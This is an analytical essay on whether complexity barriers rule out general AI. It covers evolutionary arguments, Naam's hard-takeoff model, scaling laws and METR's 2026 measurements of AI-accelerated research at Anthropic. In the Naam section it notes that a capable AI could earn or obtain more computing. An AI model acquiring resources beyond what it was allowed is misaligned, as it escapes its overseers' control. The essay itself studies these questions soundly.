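If nothing that learns from the past can cope with a non-ergodic world, people shouldn't be able to either, because their genes come from ancestors who survived in past environments and their knowledge comes from their own past. But Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is.

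They concede a lot with this answer. By their own account, a brain is a physical system, and it copes with situations unlike those that shaped it, so some physical systems can handle such situations. They can still maintain that nobody will find out how brains do it, but then non-ergodicity no longer explains why machines must fail. The explanation has to be that brains have a method that engineers can neither discover nor produce by training.

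Landgrebe and Smith do make a prediction that could support this. They reject the evidence from existing benchmarks, but expect properly designed tests to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text a language model handles). Taken literally, this is already false. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers, so almost no such sum appears in any training data. A model that has learned the method can still add them. Landgrebe and Smith probably mean situations that are new in a deeper way, but then they need a measure of how new a situation is, and they don't give one.

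### Does AGI need a model of a brain?

The argument's weakest premise is probably that AGI requires emulating the human nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith define AGI partly as an AI that can cope with the problems in people's surroundings about as adequately as people do, and their definition doesn't mention brains. They consider and reject other routes to AGI in their book, but Rapaport was not persuaded that the neural structure of human thought is essential.

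He distinguishes between simulating and emulating a behaviour. A program simulates a person's arithmetic if it gives the same answers, and emulates it if it also follows the same steps. A pocket calculator only simulates, and people accept that. He argues that AGI needs, at most, to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. It doesn't have to match any particular person, and there is no generic brain for it to copy. Small errors in a model are therefore much less of a concern, because a simulated person who chose different words from the original could still hold an intelligent conversation.

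In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT did not really understand anything and that statistical learning would have to be combined with older methods, such as programs that reason with explicit rules. He compared the book's argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, which overlooks the possibility that someone may build a rocket.

Without the premise about emulation, one can still argue that any AGI would have to act in a complex world, whatever its own design. But the objection that people act in the same world with imperfect models of it applies here too. So the existence of brains doesn't prove that a computer could do what they do, but the case that it couldn't is unconvincing. Even if a computer could, someone would still have to find the right program.

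### If evolution found intelligence, can engineers?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that human brains can show there is no barrier. He reasons that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do this, we can probably produce human-level AI before long, and so we probably will. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

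*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the hidden assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. It describes two possibilities. A smooth path of small improvements may lead from primitive nervous systems to human intelligence, with most planets that have life following it. Alternatively, human-level intelligence may require such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

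Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however rare such species are. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose a lottery company puts all the players to sleep and wakes only the winners. Each winner will see that everyone awake has won, but can't infer the odds from that.

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

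Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. After heads, a random person is certain to be in the first ten rooms, and after tails the chance is 1%. So if you learn that you are in one of those rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

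These rules lead to vastly different conclusions about evolution. If you regard yourself as a random member of the class of evolved intelligent beings, you would find an intelligent species on your planet whether its evolution was easy or hard, so the fact that we evolved is not in itself evidence for either. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who began with an open mind should consider easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce that many times as many observers like us. Other evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would hardly change this conclusion.

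That is a suspiciously strong conclusion to draw from so little. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same assumption would make anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us certain that we live in one. A sceptic about AGI can reasonably reject the assumption, and the argument then needs evidence undistorted by selection effects.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

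Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving complex learning and tool use from simple nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

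In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations of this record. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve. There may be one very hard step between a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence and ours. Or the common ancestor may, by great luck, have had an unusually extensible nervous system, from which all these animals benefited. The fact that no other species on Earth has reached our level does little to help us choose among these explanations, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Humans took the place of the dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions.

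The timing of evolution gives another clue. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. Suppose intelligence needed n hard steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The probability of completing all of them within a time t then grows roughly in proportion to tⁿ. If the habitable period is 5.5 billion years and intelligence arrived after 4.4 billion, the proportion of successful planets that succeed at least this early is

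$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n = 0.8^n$$

With seven hard steps this is 21%, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom report. With 50 steps it is about 0.001%. So there were probably not dozens of hard steps, and probably at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

This method limits the number of hard steps but not how hard they were. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar has to pick within an hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years takes a fraction of an hour, just like one that would normally take ten years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our appearance suggests that intelligence is rare. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than a planet's habitable period, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would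 be a coincidence if its typical time matched the lifetime of stars. That leaves the possibility that it typically takes far longer and we were lucky.

Luck in evolution is an obstacle to engineers only if they have to repeat the lucky step. If that step was the origin of life or of complex cells, they can ignore it, because computers don't need living cells. A lucky step in the evolution of nervous systems would matter much more. Shulman and Bostrom find that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve. This evidence moderately supports the view that a search for intelligence can succeed.

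### Is it a choice between P = NP and a miracle?

Guerzhoy argues that the same facts pose a dilemma for anyone who believes that producing a physical system with human-level language is intractable. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced humans with language. If the task is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps with a selection effect explaining why we observe it. He finds P = NP easier to accept, which is a minority but respectable view among theorists. A sceptic who relies on P ≠ NP may therefore be assuming what they need to prove.

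The dilemma is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem was supposed to cover every efficient method of learning, including any that works like evolution. But the task may be intractable in general and still have been feasible at the one problem size that evolution dealt with. Evolution also didn't have to match a target chosen in advance. It produced creatures of some kind, and we now define human-like behaviour by what they do. Finding *some* kind of general intelligence could be much easier than finding ours in particular.

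The unlikely event is also less of a problem for the sceptic than Guerzhoy suggests. If one planet in 10¹⁵ produces talking creatures, a large universe will contain many such planets, and all the talking creatures will live on them. Odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would need a universe immensely larger than the part we can see, though some cosmologists think the universe is infinite. A sceptic can consistently believe that P ≠ NP and that human intelligence evolved by great luck, but can't then cite human evolution as a sign that intelligence is easy to find.

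### What would it cost to run evolution again?

If evolution didn't need much luck, its total computation should be enough to find intelligence, and we can try to estimate it. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world, and 10⁵ neurons for each, as in a fruit fly, gives 10²⁴. They raise this to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, so it would need

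$$10^{25} \times 10^3 \times 10^9 = 10^{37}$$

operations a second. With cruder or more detailed neurons, they put the range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. (The crudest neurons they describe would actually give about 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Since computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, reaching 10³⁷ would have taken some 140 years.

Engineers could do better than evolution, which wasn't directed at producing intelligence. It also selected for immune systems and early maturity, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. In a forum discussion, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one participant guessed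 that clever simplifications might reduce the computation needed for the simulation by a factor of a million.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure in a well-known forecast of when AI would transform the world. She made several estimates of the computation needed to train an AI that could do this, most of them based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. Her highest estimate was the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 assessment of the forecast, puts this at 10⁴⁵ operations and notes that the estimate counted only nematode worms, because other animals added so little. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. Even if the computation available for training grew 3.6-fold every year, closing that gap would take about 40 years.

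Cotra's central forecast was for the 2050s, which many forecasters now consider too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the evolution estimate had little to do with this, since using only the most plausible estimate based on the human brain would barely have changed the result. The main error was underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. Cotra expected them to make computation about 30% more effective each year, mostly because of a study of one image-recognition task, but later estimates put the improvement at about 200%. With updated figures, a successor to her model gives a date around 2030. General AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody has tested any of these estimates of what it requires, and the new date could be wrong too.

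The error does show how much depends on the efficiency of the search. Nobody plans to build AI by repeating evolution with all the computation it required, so evolution's success is useful to engineers only if they can find methods that need much less. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in finding such methods must be based on something other than evolution. And someone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity would hardly need the argument from evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that a blind search could not.

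## Does designing a smarter mind become too hard for its designers?

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the science needed to build a mind gets harder as it advances. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted that by about 2045 machines far more intelligent than people would transform civilization, an event he called the singularity. Kurzweil expected progress to speed up so much that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, as measured by the rate in its first years.

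### The complexity brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a working brain, or from designing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that brain science advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons. They also argued that copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave as well as scanning it, and that AI research showed no sign of improving exponentially.

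The complexity brake, as Allen and Greaves called it, applies to both brain science and AI research. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance, and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because a closer look keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

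A brake of this kind doesn't have to stop progress. Suppose each discovery takes 10% more work than the one before. The fifty-first then takes about 117 times as much work as the first, and progress would become very slow in a field with a fixed number of scientists. But if the field's capacity for work also grew by 10% between discoveries, the pace would stay the same. Allen and Greaves claimed only a delay. According to the extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would be a very long time coming.

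Even the delay is hard to assess from this argument. AI Impacts objects that it describes progress only in qualitative terms. We can't tell whether researchers will reach the goal by a given date just from knowing that progress is slow and the goal is distant, without measuring both the speed and the distance.

### Does a designer have to understand the brain?

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) published a rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds*, in which he complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was attacking. His more substantial argument, which he also used against another sceptic, is about the genome. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he wrote that the design of the brain is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. He argued that the genome contains the design and is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

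A human brain has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even the larger figure, 100 million bytes, provides only one bit for every 125,000 connections, so the genome can't list them. It must contain rules for how a brain grows and then learns. If Kurzweil is right, researchers can ignore much of the variation that troubled Allen and Greaves, because it results from the rules and isn't part of the design.

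But a short design can be hard to find. Hirahara's theorem about learning programs, for example, concerns cases in which it is infeasible to find out whether a short program exists. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry does part of the building. Kurzweil's figure is therefore good evidence that a mind doesn't need an enormous blueprint, but we can't infer much from it about how long people will take to write one.

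A simpler objection is that builders don't need to understand what they build. Cannon raised it in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), within days of Allen and Greaves's article. He suggested that scanners might let engineers simulate a brain without knowing how it works. Engineers have since made far more progress by training neural networks instead. They choose a network's structure, an error measure and training data, and the training procedure then sets billions of numerical weights. Nobody knows what most of these weights do. The networks borrow a rough idea from neuroscience, but their makers built them without a theory of human thought.

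So the brain's complexity is not much of an obstacle to designing a mind from scratch, the third of Allen and Greaves's routes. Their complexity brake could still slow AI research itself if each improvement in training takes more specialists and experiments than the last.

Neuroscientists have reasons to think that explaining the brain may be even harder than Allen and Greaves suggested. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025) discuss attempts to match laws of behaviour to measurements of neurons. One such law is that perceived brightness grows with the logarithm of a light patch's physical contrast, so each doubling of the contrast adds the same amount of perceived brightness. A match would be a group of neurons whose activity follows the same curve. After nearly two centuries, neuroscientists have found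 few robust matches of this kind, and Ozkirli and colleagues argue that we should expect this, partly for methodological and conceptual reasons. They also argue that complexity barriers may limit the mapping, in which case it may be impossible to reduce behaviour to brain activity.

Such a barrier could arise if, for example, a behaviour depended on ten neurons out of 1,000 and no smaller group gave any hint of the connection. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about eight million years to test them all. Real brains may offer plenty of hints. Even if they don't, the difficulty is in *explaining* behaviour, and children develop brains that produce it without anyone mapping which neurons are responsible.

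### Could too much complexity make a system unstable?

Susnjak and colleagues suggest another way complexity could limit AI. Some neuroscientists think that brains work best at a boundary between order and disorder, sometimes called the edge of chaos. Susnjak and colleagues ask what would happen if an AI system became so complex that it crossed that boundary into disorder.

They simulated imaginary systems with scores on 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmarks. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the average score serves as the measure of the system's complexity. While the average is below 0.8, each score P changes at every step according to

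$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \frac{g}{1+P}$$

where g is a random gain, usually positive and averaging at most 0.05. A score of 0.5 with a gain of 0.03 therefore rises to 0.52. Once the average passes 0.8, random noise with a mean of zero replaces the gains. The scores then wander up and down, and a program tries to detect the change from their growing variability. In new simulations it did so within ten steps about 63% of the time with two benchmarks, and about 96% of the time with twenty.

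The instability is an assumption of the model. Susnjak and colleagues wrote the noise into the equations, and they describe the threshold of 0.8 as arbitrary. The simulations show that a broad set of benchmarks could help to reveal this kind of erratic behavior if AI systems developed it, but they aren't evidence that real systems will. The measure of complexity is also odd, since a small network that does well on easy tests would count as more complex than a huge one that does badly on hard tests.

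The paper itself argued that language models would probably level off before they became complex enough to be unstable, partly because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each piece of text, however hard the question is. Newer models partly get round this by writing out their working at length before they answer, so harder questions can receive more computation.

### If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence

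Allen and Greaves were mainly concerned with human designers, while Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, considers AI designers. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he disputes the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a still smarter one even faster, until machines are far more intelligent than people. He argues that most interesting problems are non-linear, meaning that a problem twice as large is more than twice as hard.

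Naam compares the problem to chemistry. Only the smallest molecules can feasibly be simulated exactly, and he says that even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. (Some approximations have since done much better than he expected. AlphaFold 2, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins by learning from known examples.) Naam calculates that if designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and all the improvements together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence.

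Naam doesn't state a formula, but a simple one reproduces his numbers. Let the original team have intelligence 1, and suppose that it can build an AI of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind is the square of its intelligence, the team has done 2² = 4 units of work. A mind of intelligence I does I times as much in the same period, or 4I units, so its successor has intelligence

$$I_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{4I} = 2\sqrt{I}$$

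If the first mind has intelligence 2, its successors have intelligence 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83. These levels approach 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 can build only another of intelligence 4.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an older version of the essay, in which the AI of intelligence 2 could build one only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure comes from √2 ÷ 2, which leaves out the factor that lets a team build something smarter than itself. Branwen objected that this makes no sense, since an AI could always copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. The current version of the essay avoids this objection.

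Branwen's other objections still apply. Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing, but a capable AI could earn or obtain more. And an intelligence explosion could have enormous consequences even if it ended at four times the ability of the entire team that built the first AI.

Naam writes that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents people from building a mind, though he expected it to be harder than many forecasters thought. The argument starts with a machine that already surpasses its designers, so it has no bearing on whether people can build the first such machine.

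### What happens if the work accumulates?

The ceiling of 4 depends on this version of the model's assumption that every generation starts afresh. The AI of intelligence 2.83 has to design a mind from scratch, without its predecessors' notes, code or data, whereas real researchers build on what others have done.

The next calculation is not Naam's or Branwen's. Keep the square law, but let W be all the research done so far, so that reaching intelligence I takes W = I² units in total. Suppose also that research speed is proportional to intelligence, so that dW/dt = cI for some constant c. Then

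$$2I\,\frac{dI}{dt} = cI \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{2}$$

Intelligence now rises by the same amount every year, with no ceiling. If the step from 1 to 2 takes a year, the AI passes 4 after three years and reaches 10 after nine. The step from 1 to 2 requires 4 − 1 = 3 units of work, and the step from 9 to 10 requires 100 − 81 = 19. But the researchers are also more than six times as capable during the later step, so both steps take a year.

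The same calculation for other laws of difficulty, again not Naam's, gives these results:

| Difficulty of reaching intelligence I | Each generation starts afresh | Work accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| I | doubles every generation | exponential growth |
| I^1.5 | approaches 8 | growth speeds up, roughly as time squared |
| I² | approaches 4 | the same gain every year |
| I³ | approaches 2.83 | growth slows but never stops |
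| 2^I | approaches 4 | each level eventually takes nearly twice as long as the last |

The square law and the exponential law lead to the same ceiling when each generation starts afresh, though the exact match is a coincidence (4² = 2⁴). If work accumulates across generations instead, only the exponential law produces anything like a complexity barrier. So a levelling-off in Naam's model is not evidence that minds become infeasible to design.

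The accumulating version also has doubtful assumptions. A mind twice as intelligent may not do research twice as fast if it has to wait for experiments to finish. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out growth in computing power. If computing power doubled every year and research speed doubled with it, even the square law would give exponential growth.

Economists describe the problem in a similar way, using a quantity r, the returns to research, which the forum essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains. Doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2ʳ, and a self-sustaining loop that keeps getting faster requires r greater than 1. Under the square law, doubling the accumulated work multiplies intelligence by only √2, so r is one half.

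Naam also gives the real example of Intel, whose tens of thousands of employees use computers to design better chips, which go into the computers that help design the next chips. This loop has helped chips improve for decades, but the time they take to double in performance stayed roughly constant. Naam is right that this was not a runaway explosion, but performance kept doubling instead of levelling off at twice its starting level, so his example fits the accumulating model better than his own. The comparison is also imperfect, because the chips got faster while the engineers stayed about as intelligent.

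### AI systems that do AI research

By 2026 there was some direct evidence. That autumn, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they argued that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand now developing the most advanced models. They also accepted that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent such an explosion.

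InfoCom also reports the paper's figures from Anthropic, whose AI systems in August 2026 were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

Naam returned to the subject in September with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which estimated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He noted that Anthropic's chart showed no research tasks that an AI had completed with full autonomy. In OpenAI's internal data, models working without human help finished only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas one model had managed the same rate on three-hour coding tasks in a standard test. Naam admits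 that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason not to infer from coding tests alone that AI can run a research programme.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that AI progress had not yet accelerated. This claim soon looked weaker. In November the evaluation organisation METR published findings from eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

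The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

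Anthropic's position is also qualified. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that too. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that it based this on its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

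In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, far more than METR's factor of 1.9 for the company. METR gave these answers little weight, but both numbers could be right. If AI does half the work of research twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed of research until it took over some of the other half. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

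Both sides can find support in the economics. Noahpinion describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has been costing more and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is the complexity brake expressed in terms of cost. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years, largely through persistence.

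A single doubling in the pace of research can't decide between these views, because the laws in the table differ in how long later doublings take. If research speed is proportional to intelligence, work accumulates and the supply of computing stays fixed, each doubling of research speed takes twice as long as the one before under the square law, and the same time under the linear law. In a runaway loop, each doubling would be quicker than the last. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure several doublings in a row and subtract the effect of extra computing, and so far they have measured at most one.

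## Do measurements of current AI systems show a barrier?

If a complexity barrier exists, each further gain in ability should take more resources than the last, without limit, and new methods should not reduce the resources needed. Both patterns should eventually appear in data on AI systems.

Even a smooth rise in scores can't rule out a barrier, because exponential growth in computing power can hide an exponential rise in the resources needed for further gains. The rise in scores slows only when developers can no longer afford the added computation, and so far their spending on it has kept growing. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used for leading models grew about fourfold a year. We therefore have to compare scores with the resources used to achieve them, and then see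 whether better methods change that relationship.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model predicts text badly. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so certainty scores 0 and a 50% guess scores 0.69. When computation C was the limiting resource, the average loss followed

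$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where C₀ is a constant. To halve L, one has to multiply C by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Model size and data had formulas of the same kind:

| Limiting resource | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |

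The formula relating loss to computation held over a hundred-million-fold increase in computation, but an increase that large lowers the loss only by a factor of 2.5. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Later researchers therefore added a constant, which fits the data better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains. The best-known version came from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

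$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes the second term as the error from using a finite network and the third as the error from limited training. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between model size and data.

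The million-fold figure is for halving the total loss, which includes a floor of errors no machine could avoid. Hoffmann's team estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. With the best division of the budget, the loss above the floor then shrinks in proportion to C raised to −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.15, so halving this avoidable part takes about 90 times as much computation. Ord thinks the newer results make matters worse, because the curve for total loss bends and each reduction takes even more computation than Kaplan's formula predicts. But a floor would produce a bend like this even if the avoidable error kept shrinking steadily.

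None of these formulas can be safely extended far beyond the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one experimental range to another.

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which counts against the claim that learning a general AI from data is infeasible. The standard bound on sample complexity would suggest the opposite, since larger networks are more flexible. But that bound covers the worst-case distribution, and human text seems to be much easier to learn from.

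### Lower error and greater ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens take little reasoning to predict. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2. By Kaplan's formula, that increase would lower the loss by only 19%, yet GPT-3 could do simple sums that GPT-2 got wrong.

Small reductions in error can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 2% of steps completes the task 13% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%, and an error rate of 0.1% raises it to 90%. But a model can also lower its loss by learning to spell rare surnames, without getting better at reasoning. Marcus made a related objection in 2022, that predicting the words in a sentence is not the deep comprehension that real AI would require. So we can't tell from a scaling law for loss how many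 more resources an increase in ability will take.

### Do better methods change the curve?

Ord points out that if accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This growth is polynomial, which computer scientists usually class as tractable, but he notes that they rarely meet exponents above 3 and would hardly call such a problem tractable in practice. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that after a couple more halvings "probably it's game over".

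The main reply is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. Ord cites Epoch's estimate that better algorithms each year cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third of what it was the year before. He answers that this lowers only the constant factor in the formula relating computation to quality, so if improving quality required exponentially more computation before, it still does.

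He would be right about a single improvement, but repeated improvements compound. Suppose some level of performance costs a million times today's largest budget. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, that level becomes affordable on today's budget in about 13 years, or in under six if the budget also quadruples each year. A barrier would require the improvements to stop or shrink. They may, but the scaling formula is not evidence that they will, because it describes only what happens when the method stays the same.

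Ord suggests that current systems' inefficiency is a sign that better approaches exist, since people learn without reading the whole internet. He doesn't claim that every method must scale badly. Marcus also aimed his criticism at "pure scaling", and compared scaling laws to Moore's Law, a trend in chip production that lasted for decades before arguably slowing down.

Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the two using a chart that OpenAI published for its model o1. On a mathematics test for strong school students, 100 times as much reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times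 as much reinforcement learning.

In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord found that reinforcement learning raised the score on another mathematics test by 6 percentage points when the length of reasoning stayed fixed. Letting the model reason up to 30 times as long added 28 more points, but made every use cost 30 times as much. In October 2025, Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which he considered infeasible.

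Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. It also cites an experiment in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. If that held for o1, the 10,000-fold increase would become a 100-fold one. The experiment used far less computation than o1, so the result may not apply to o1, but it is a counterexample to the idea that better algorithms can change only the constant.

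### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a system is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly about software. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each one and fits a curve to its successes. The curve can be written as

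$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β (unrelated to the exponent in Hoffmann's formula) describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months. By the spring of 2026 METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few long ones it fails. METR then can't tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100, so a plateau in the estimates at that point would reflect the limits of the test.

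*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

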